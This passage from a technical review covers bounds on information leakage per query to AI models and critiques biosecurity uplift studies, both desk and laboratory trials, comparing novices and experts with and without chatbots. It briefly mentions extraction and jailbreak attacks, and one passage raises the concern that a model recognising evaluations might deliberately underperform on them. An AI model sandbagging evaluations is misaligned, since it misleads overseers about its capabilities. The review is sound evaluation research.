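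A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats. With a budget of 4 nats per answer, the provider's chance of guessing the code is at most 34% after one answer, about 63% after two and 89% after three. After four answers the total budget is 16 nats, which is more than the code contains, so the formula no longer limits the chance. As with randomised response, a budget that covers less than a third of the information still allows a substantial chance of learning all of it.

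Small budgets also removed most of the benefit. On school maths problems whose numbers the cloud couldn't see, a small model that scored 41% alone reached 83% with an unlimited budget. Sending the cloud the whole problem gave 92%. Answers with an unlimited budget used 52 to 72 nats on average. A budget of 64 nats recovered about two-thirds of the gain, while 16 nats or less left accuracy close to that of the cloud model working without the numbers. For this task, the cloud could instead write a program without seeing the numbers, and the device could run it privately. This scored 69% and leaked nothing about the numbers.

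The ledger depends on comparing what the system writes with what it would write without the private file. To apply it to weapons knowledge, a developer would need a comparison model that lacked the dangerous knowledge but was otherwise equally capable.

### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin ask how many queries an adversary needs if each reply leaks a given amount. They treat the model as a noisy channel, in which each query returns a signal Z about the adversary's target T. The signal may be the reply alone or may also include the model's visible reasoning or token probabilities. The leakage per query is the mutual information I(Z;T), in bits.

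Their main theorem says that an adversary who accepts a probability of error ε needs at least

N = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries, where I is the leakage of the most revealing query. At an error of 1%, log₂(1/ε) is about 6.6. If each reply leaked a tenth of a bit, the adversary would need at least 67 queries. A developer could then limit each user to fewer than that.

The theorem is wrong for yes-or-no targets. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be yes or no and the model always states it correctly. Each reply leaks one bit, so the adversary needs only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of seven. The theorem also fails for models that reveal less. Randomised response with t = 10% leaks a tenth of a bit per query, and an adversary who guesses if no reply has revealed the answer reaches 1% error after 38 queries.

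| Model's behaviour on a yes-or-no question | Bits per query | Queries the formula demands | Queries that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always states the answer | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| States the answer 10% of the time | 0.1 | 67 | 38 |

The error is in the last step of the proof. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error to remaining uncertainty, says that

total information ≥ H(T) − h(ε)

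where H(T) is the initial uncertainty and h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For an evenly balanced yes-or-no target, H(T) is 1 bit and h(0.01) is about 0.08, so the adversary needs about 0.92 bits in total. Kaneko and Baldwin correctly note that the remaining uncertainty is no more than log₂(1/ε), but then conclude that the adversary must gather at least that much information. This doesn't follow. A yes-or-no target never holds more than one bit, however small the permitted error.

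Kaneko and Baldwin's NeurIPS 2025 version keeps the theorem. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?*, an article from their university, MBZUAI, presents the formula as a way to predict the minimum number of queries an adversary needs. A developer who used it to set a limit of six queries could give away the answer on the first query.

A separate bound in the paper survives for targets with many possible values. If there are K equally likely values and the replies are independent given the target, the adversary needs at least

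N = ((1 − ε) × log₂ K − 1) / I(Z;T)

queries. For a six-digit code, a 1% error and a tenth of a bit per query, this gives 188. At a 10% error it gives 170, so the size of the secret matters much more than the permitted error. The original formula's 67 is also a valid minimum here, but a weak one.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried to extract system prompts, jailbreak the models and recover text that unlearning was supposed to remove, using up to 2,000 queries per attack. They plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. The average slopes for the seven models were between −0.97 and −1.03 for attacks that adapted to earlier replies, and between −0.32 and 0.26 for attacks that only paraphrased a fixed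 request.

Attacks needed about 1,000 queries when the adversary saw only the reply, about 100 with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Even without the theorem, this is a good reason for developers to hide token probabilities and reasoning.

The slopes are harder to interpret, especially for jailbreaks, where the target is whether a classifier flags the reply. Because the reply alone determines this label, the true mutual information equals the label's entropy, which depends on how often attacks succeed. When successes are rare, a higher success rate both raises the entropy and reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Part of the trend may therefore follow from the definitions alone, though the flat slopes for paraphrasing suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

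The leakage figures are estimates. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small network to detect the relationship between replies and targets, using three methods that each estimate a lower bound on mutual information, and kept the largest result. They call this conservative, but for a developer, underestimating leakage is the more dangerous error. If the estimate is 0.1 bits per query and the truth is 0.2, the developer will expect an attack to take twice as many queries as the true figure implies.

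### Older measures for guessing

Computer security researchers had already developed measures for an adversary who gets one guess. Their field, quantitative information flow, studies how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) defines a secret's vulnerability V as the highest probability that an adversary guesses it in a single try. Min-entropy leakage is

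log₂(V after the output / V before the output)

where "V after" is an average over the possible outputs.

The table applies this to two safeguards for a random six-digit code. One is randomised response with t = 2%. The other always tells the adversary whether the code is among the first 80,000 possibilities, and nothing more.

| Safeguard | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the code in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
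|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the whole code 2% of the time | 0.40 bits | 2% | 14.3 bits |
| Always says whether the code is in the first 80,000 | 0.40 bits | 0.0002% | 1 bit |

Mutual information rates the two safeguards as equal, although the adversary is 10,000 times as likely to guess the code under randomised response.

A related measure, g-leakage, uses a gain function in place of the single guess, so it also covers adversaries who have several tries or profit from a partly correct guess. The evaluator might not know the right gain function, but *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* cites a "miracle" theorem that helps. For a given system, the greatest possible g-leakage is never more than the greatest possible min-entropy leakage, whichever gain function applies. *Beyond Epsilon* (2026) likewise treats this maximum as an upper bound on all average-case leakage. It equals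 the maximal leakage that Issa and colleagues proposed:

maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

For each possible output y, the evaluator takes the highest probability that any secret x gives it, then adds up these probabilities. The formula contains no prior, so the evaluator needn't guess what the adversary already believes.

Maximal leakage is an average over outputs, so it understates the 2% of cases in which randomised response releases the code and the adversary gains all 19.9 bits. *Information Density Bounds for Privacy* (2024) mentions a newer variant, pointwise maximal leakage, that assesses each output separately, so a rare full disclosure counts in full.

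An evaluator can't compute this sum over everything a chatbot might write, but the formula still gives a simple limit. No term in the sum exceeds 1, so a system with m possible outputs leaks at most log₂ m bits. A service that answers only yes or no leaks at most ten bits over ten queries, whatever the adversary, the questions or the dependence between replies. Those ten replies raise the chance of guessing a six-digit code at most 1,024-fold, to about 0.1%. For a single free-text reply of 500 tokens, with a vocabulary of 150,000, the limit is about 8,600 bits, which is far too high to guarantee any useful protection.

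## Uplift studies of planning and knowledge tasks

An evaluator can measure what people achieve with a chatbot's help, even though nobody can yet put a useful limit on what it might reveal in free text. An uplift study uses people working without the model as the baseline, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what an adversary already knows. Most published studies concern biological weapons, and most are desk exercises in which participants write plans or answer difficult questions, because laboratory trials are slow and expensive.

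### How an uplift study works

A well-designed study has five steps:

1. The researchers decide which adversary worries them, such as a novice working alone, and recruit people with similar training.
2. They divide the participants at random into two groups. The control group can use the internet but no language models, and the treatment group can use both. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so any gap between their scores comes from the model or from chance.
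3. Both groups work on the same task with the same time limit. The task resembles part of a dangerous project but is safe enough to run.
4. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it.
5. The researchers compare the average scores.

Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so these studies can't use a placebo as a drug trial would. The control group also has to avoid the AI-written summaries that search engines now show above their results.

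Researchers can report the effect as a difference or as a ratio. Suppose the control group averages 20% on a task and the treatment group 40%. The difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 2. On a harder task the averages might be 1% and 5%, a difference of only 4 points but a ratio of 5. Which result worries a developer more would depend on which measure they used.

A small study can easily miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs the true difference to be at least about

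2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation of their scores, a measure of how much people vary. With 100 people per group, the study can detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. With 25 the figure is 0.8, and with ten it is about 1.25.

### Two early null results

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the first studies, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). In it, 36 people worked in teams of three to plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and even the plans written with a model's help had serious flaws.

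Each team produced one plan, so the study compared about a dozen plans across three conditions. With four plans per condition, the study could reliably detect a model's effect only if it raised scores by more than two standard deviations. The teams also used public versions of the models and had trouble getting past refusals. The models may have contained little useful information, or they may have refused to provide it.

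OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students who had some biology training. OpenAI assigned half of each group to the internet alone and half to the internet plus GPT-4. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker refusals. Graders marked the answers on ten-point scales, and the average gains from GPT-4 were:

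| Participants | Gain in accuracy | Gain in completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.88 points | 0.82 points |
| Students | 0.25 points | 0.41 points |

None of these gains was statistically significant. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of two points, a study with 25 people in each group would detect a true gain of 0.88 points only about a third of the time. The result rules out a very large effect from GPT-4 but is compatible with a moderate one.

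Whether the model could refuse changes what each kind of result means:

| | No measurable uplift | Clear uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals active | The model lacked the knowledge, withheld it, or the study was too small | People got help despite the safeguards |
| Refusals removed | The model gave these people little help, or the study was too small | The model could help an adversary who got past the safeguards |

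The RAND study is in the top left of this table, and the expert half of OpenAI's study is in the bottom left. Neither is evidence that later models are safe.

### Novices with several models and more time

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. "Dual-use" research can serve harmless or harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer. The study covered eight sets of tasks, with time limits from 1.5 hours for a single question to 13 hours for the longest problem.

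The participants were 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models from one task to the next, so each person served as their own control. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each typically did one coding task, with or without models.

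In the treatment condition, participants could use and compare several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' normal safeguards were active. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were in it.

People with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. The table shows four results, including the exception.

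| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 points |

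The virology test shows the largest effect by ratio but the smallest of the three gains by difference.

The gap between the groups on the 13-hour task could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper at the start, which removed much of the searching that a model could have helped with. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

### What "4.16 times as accurate" means

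Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also report accuracy of about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is a ratio of only about 3.4.

The mismatch arises because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 0.219, which converts back to an accuracy of 18%. An odds ratio stays close to the ordinary ratio when both rates are low and moves away from it as they rise:

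| Accuracy without models | Accuracy if the odds rise 4.16 times | Ordinary ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| 25% | 58% | 2.3 | 33 points |
| 50% | 81% | 1.6 | 31 points |

Given a baseline of 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with models. The improvement is therefore well established for these participants, but they still got more than four out of five answers wrong.

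But an accuracy of 17% understates what they knew, because several of the tests ask people to pick out every true statement from a list and give no credit for a partly correct selection. Someone who guessed whether each of five statements was true would get all five right only about 3% of the time, so the control group's 5.1% on the virology test may be little better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and the people with models did better on that measure too.

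Neither measure translates directly into danger. Suppose a project requires solving three such problems in a row, with one attempt at each. The chance of success is about 0.01% at an accuracy of 5% per problem and about 0.5% at 17%. The second chance is almost 40 times the first, but the project would still fail 99.5% of the time. With many attempts and a way to check each answer, the chance of success would be much higher in both cases.

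### Better than experts, worse than the models

Four of the task sets had scores from human experts, and the novices with models beat the experts on three. The novices scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2% for the experts, and 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0% for the experts. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

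This comparison favours the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could not use language models. It shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outscore a hurried expert on written questions. This is less alarming than it may sound, but it would have been implausible a few years earlier.

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research skills, they scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for the novices. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which the novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. But some participants had found those questions online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data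 on that test early.

An uplift score therefore measures the participants' skill with chatbots as well as the model's knowledge. On most of these tests, an adversary who copied the best model's answers would have beaten the average participant. The participants may also have lacked motivation. Most of those answering written questions were hourly staff who got no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to persist.

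Participants also did not know when the models had helped. Those who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered anyone, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure is weak evidence because it comes from language models that labelled participants' written comments, and the same labelling detected model refusals in the comments of 22% of internet-only participants, who had no model. A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, argues that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger safeguards anyway. If so, the lack of difficulty provides little evidence about what would happen to someone making openly dangerous requests.

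### Turning a ratio into a threshold

Developers run uplift trials mainly to decide how strong a model's safeguards need to be. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group averaged 25%, and the group that used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as high.

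Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more would mean a significant increase in risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold and released the model under stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3. Zhang and colleagues cite Anthropic's trials as one factor in that decision.

They also point out that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. With so few people, a ratio can cross a threshold by chance. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 3.2, above Anthropic's lower threshold. In a group of ten, one person scoring 50 points lower would lower the average by that much.

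The control group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. When the controls score 25%, perfect plans from everyone else would give a ratio of 4, so the trial could not reach 5. An easier task or better-informed participants would lower the maximum further, just as a better-informed adversary lowers the highest possible IIL.

Anthropic's later trials show why its ratios can't be read as a trend:

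| Model | Participants | Task | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Novices | Plan for acquiring a weapon | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | PhD-level experts | Virology planning task | 1.97 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | PhD-level biologists | Plan for a catastrophic biological scenario | 1.7 |

The ratio fell while the models became more capable. In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists in the control group scored 0.37 out of 1 without any model, so the ratio could not have exceeded 2.7. Those with the model scored 0.64, a statistically significant gain of 0.27, although the graders did not consider even the best plans fully viable.

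Anthropic has since concluded that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with only a basic technical background. Another trial with novices was very unlikely to change which safeguards such models needed, so trials with experts had become more informative.

OpenAI's threshold also refers to novices, but OpenAI did not wait for a trial to show that a model had crossed it. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the company expected its next models to reach the "High" level of risk and was concerned about "novice uplift", in which a model enables people with limited scientific knowledge to create dangerous weapons. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent the following month, it treated the product as High and activated the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence of such uplift. This precaution reduces the harm from an underpowered study, because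 a developer that acts before it has proof doesn't treat a null result as a reason to relax its safeguards.

The choice of baseline also affects these decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A trial whose control group uses today's internet measures something different, because today's internet already contains material that earlier models helped people write. If each new model were compared only with the resources available just before its release, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that no single trial would detect.

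### What OpenAI measured for GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates its biology tests into those for the High level, those for a more severe level called Critical, and additional tests for information only. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picks out four tests that he hadn't seen before:

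- Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have memorised the answers.
- EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and scores their accuracy and novelty separately.
- A simulation by the company Sequitur Research tests how much of a laboratory project lasting several weeks the model can carry out with no human guidance after the start.
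- In a red-teaming exercise, two experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards and tried to draw out ideas for new biological threats with simple, open-ended prompts.

All four measure what the model can do rather than comparing people who have it with people who don't, so someone must then judge how much those capabilities would help an adversary. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet set a threshold for worrying uplift on the laboratory simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, likewise lists question sets and prediction tasks as its biology tests.

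Tests of this kind are quick enough to run before every release, and they avoid relying on participants who may use the model badly. As models do more of the work themselves, the skill of the person asking may also matter less. But a model that recognises a test could deliberately underperform. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises this worry about the biology results, because scores on the High-level tests fell slightly and OpenAI had found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra.

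The two pandemic experts concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra was weak at inventing biological threats and struggled to combine known concepts in new ways. Their prompts imitated an adversary without specialised knowledge. An expert playing a novice can still recognise a good idea among many poor ones, which a real novice might not. The model therefore probably had a better chance of appearing dangerous than it would have had in a trial with novices. This makes the reassuring verdict somewhat stronger, although it still rests on the judgement of two people, with no control group.

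### Novices or experts

Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Few people have the training to attempt a biological weapon, and a model that supplied the missing expertise could greatly enlarge that group. Novices also have the most room to improve, which makes an effect easier to detect.

Novices start so far from success that even a large improvement may leave them harmless. People with relevant training are closer, so modest help could be enough. They can also ask better questions and notice more of the model's mistakes. Experts might therefore become dangerous before novices do, and a developer that waited for novice uplift would notice the risk late. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts' accuracy rose by over three times as many points as students' did, which fits this view, although both gains could have been due to chance.

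The ratio can't settle the dispute because it leaves out how many people would try. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from one in a million to four in a million, and an expert's from 5% to 10%. The ratio is 4 for novices and 2 for experts. But if a million novices and 1,000 experts try, the expected number of successes rises by three among the novices and by 50 among the experts. With 100 million novices, the rise among novices would be 300. An evaluator therefore needs both the absolute change in each group's chance of success and an estimate of how many people in each group would try. An uplift study supplies only the absolute change.

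Language models do not always help people with expertise. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological threat. Those with language models did slightly worse than those without, partly because the models' false statements misled them, though the difference was not statistically significant. A study that recruited only specialists in that exact subject might have missed this misleading effect.

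Trials with experts are harder to arrange, so evaluators sometimes rely on expert opinion. In the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, specialists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio judge that OpenAI's model could give experts meaningful uplift. They based this on their own assessment of the model's answers, without comparing two groups. Specialists can tell whether an answer is correct and hard to find, but they may misjudge how much faster or further a colleague would get with it.

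### Written scores, withheld results and old models

Written plans resemble a real project more closely than multiple-choice questions do, but one fatal mistake can ruin a plan that scores well on every other point. A plan that earns 63% of the marks does not have a 63% chance of working, and doubling a plan's marks might leave its chance at zero. A small gain in marks can also greatly raise the chance of success, if the model supplies the one missing detail that made an otherwise competent plan fail.

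Outsiders can rarely check these studies. Developers have good reason to hide the tasks and the best plans, which could help an adversary, but some also withhold the scores. Meta reported running a novice uplift trial for Llama 4 but did not give the results. OpenAI published the overall verdict of its two pandemic experts but withheld their findings. A developer could release the group sizes, the average scores and their spread without revealing anything dangerous, and readers could then judge whether a null result was informative.

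New models also come out before trials are finished. Claude Opus 4 was released halfway through data collection for Zhang and colleagues' study, and only 11% of participants used it. When the study was published in February 2026, all the models it tested were at least nine months old. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the newer model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, more than twice the 27.7% scored by novices using models. The scores are not exactly comparable, because SecureBio used the full test and left out questions the model refused, while the novices answered only 60 questions. Still, the gap is large enough that Zhang and colleagues' study probably understates what a novice could now get right on such a test. The gap doesn't show by how much, because participants often failed to use the knowledge in their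 own models.

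## Uplift trials in the laboratory

A novice who can answer virology questions with a chatbot's help may still be unable to grow cells without contaminating them. The few earlier public studies that tested people in a laboratory were small or short. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial with 153 novices, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Access to models made no clear difference to how many people finished the main tasks, but people with access did better on several narrower measures.

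### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 was added partway through. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filtered answers can't explain a lack of uplift.

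The tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The first task was a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task was measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

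Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together so that the scorers wouldn't know which group a sample came from. Instruments then measured the results, which requires less judgement than marking a written plan.

The team registered the trial before it began and registered a full analysis plan before anyone could compare the groups. After the trial, but before that comparison, the team lowered the pass mark for producing the virus because participants had worked with only small amounts of material. The change applied equally to both groups.

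### How the verdict changes with the outcome

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet managed it, and four of the 77 with models. The other outcomes give a more favourable picture of the models:

| Outcome | Status | With models | Internet only | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Planned, main outcome | 5.2% | 6.6% | P = 0.759 |
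| Growing cells | Planned, secondary outcome | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | Planned, supporting analysis | 79.7% | 62.5% | P = 0.025 |
| Success at a typical task | Chosen after the trial | 1.42 times as likely | – | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Progress through each task's steps | Exploratory | Further | Less far | 81% to 96% probability that models helped |

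The P values come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the models helped. The model group also did slightly better at measuring liquids, producing the virus and measuring RNA, and slightly worse at assembling DNA, but chance could easily explain all of these differences.

The result for growing cells narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold among all participants and passed it among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions. This attendance rule excluded 12 people from the internet group and 13 from the model group, so uneven dropout probably didn't create the gap. However, a two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that models do harm, would double the P value for those 128 to about 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests, because they considered each task a distinct skill. If the models had no effect and the tests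 were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. But the model group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. Together, these results suggest that the models probably helped with this task.

The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that combines all five tasks and allows for differences between people. It gives an 85.5% probability that access to AI models helps at all with a typical task. The interval includes both a 26% drop in the success rate and a rise to more than two and a half times the rate without access.

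The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the step. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Some early steps required only starting the task or requesting materials, which a chatbot can speed up without bringing the person closer to success. The planned measure of partial progress was a single milestone for each task. On that measure, the model group was ahead on three of the four tasks and almost level on the other, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

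### Nine people out of 153

The main outcome is the closest of these to a real project, since failing at any core task would mean failing to build the virus. But only nine people achieved it, so it provides little evidence about the models. Two more successes in the model group would have put that group ahead. The internet group had five successes, so the model group would have needed 13, a rate about 2.6 times as high, for a statistically significant result.

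The team had expected many more successes. From pilot tests, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, which gave the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. It expected 53% of the internet group to succeed at growing cells, and 55% did. It was far too optimistic about the other two tasks, expecting success rates of 58.5% for assembling DNA and 42% for producing the virus, when the observed rates were 18% and 12%.

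At the observed success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a doubling 80% of the time would take more than 300 people per group, about four times the actual group size. The null result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in these conditions, but weak evidence against a doubling.

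Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains why finer measures can detect more. Success rates on some individual tasks and steps were closer to 50%, so a few lucky people had less influence on the comparison. An evaluator must therefore choose between a rare outcome that closely resembles the danger and a common one that is easier to measure but resembles it less.

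Multiplying the success rates for separate tasks would understate how many novices could finish all of them, because some people were better at laboratory work than others. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA and nine produced the virus. If those successes had been unrelated, about two people would have done both, but five did.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict them. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. These were the median predictions for completing the core tasks:

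| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, although there were only 17 of them. They may have underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner.

The trial provides stronger evidence about the baseline than about the models. Even allowing for chance, the internet group's result is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 15%, half of what the virologists expected. That gave forecasters a reason to lower their estimates of risk, even though the effect of the models remained uncertain. In a follow-up survey, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median rose to 0.7% when they were asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of the model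 group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

Novices in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues had scored several times higher on virology questions when they used models from the same period. The laboratory result may have been weaker because novices lacked physical skills that text can't teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. People in the model group sent about 23 prompts a day, but those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. During the trial, the model group came to see the models as less useful, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

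In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND presented evidence for another explanation. They re-examined the DNA task using the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which a chatbot should be able to help with.

According to the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, or 21%, which made it look as though most of them had a sound plan and failed at the bench. But the coding counted a request as correct if it included the right materials among wrong ones. The notebooks gave a different picture of each person's last attempt:

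| Model group, DNA task | People |
|---|---|
| Started in the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right combination of materials | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 41% succeeded. Of the 48 who requested materials and failed, 31 had no workable plan, so their last attempt would have failed even with flawless lab technique. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12.

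That figure is probably optimistic, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 people failed with a plan that could have worked. The reanalysis recoded only the model group, not the internet group, so it can't show whether the models caused more wrong choices than people would have made anyway. It does show that the models often gave incorrect advice, which agrees with Hong and colleagues' reading of the conversations.

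The recoding also weakens the finding about progress through steps, because requesting the correct materials was one of the steps in the DNA task. Some of the progress Hong and colleagues recorded in that task was made with a plan that could not work.

If the project had been forbidden, a grader looking for detailed instructions could have counted many of these wrong answers as successful attacks.

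The cause of failure matters because developers can correct a model's mistakes much faster than people can acquire manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 results, but not this reanalysis, expected 7% of the model group to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. The reanalysis is a reason to expect a higher figure, but how much higher is uncertain because a novice must still recognise good advice, follow it and carry out the physical work.

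### Ten people at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot was too small to settle much. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model. They had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which took about three days. Anyone who failed could try once more.

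| Outcome | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final test detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The model group did better on every outcome, but a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With one success in the internet group, only five successes out of five in the model group would have been statistically significant. An expert also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the internet group's results don't show what volunteers could do with the internet alone.

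Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that a detailed record of what each person did is more useful than a single verdict. They recommend dividing a task into independent segments, so that someone who fails early can still attempt the rest and researchers can see where people get stuck.

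The researchers' own observations support part of this argument, because while designing the study they found two problems that no success rate would have revealed. A version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that developers could limit misuse by having models refuse to explain how to operate particular equipment, although such refusals would also affect students and legitimate researchers.

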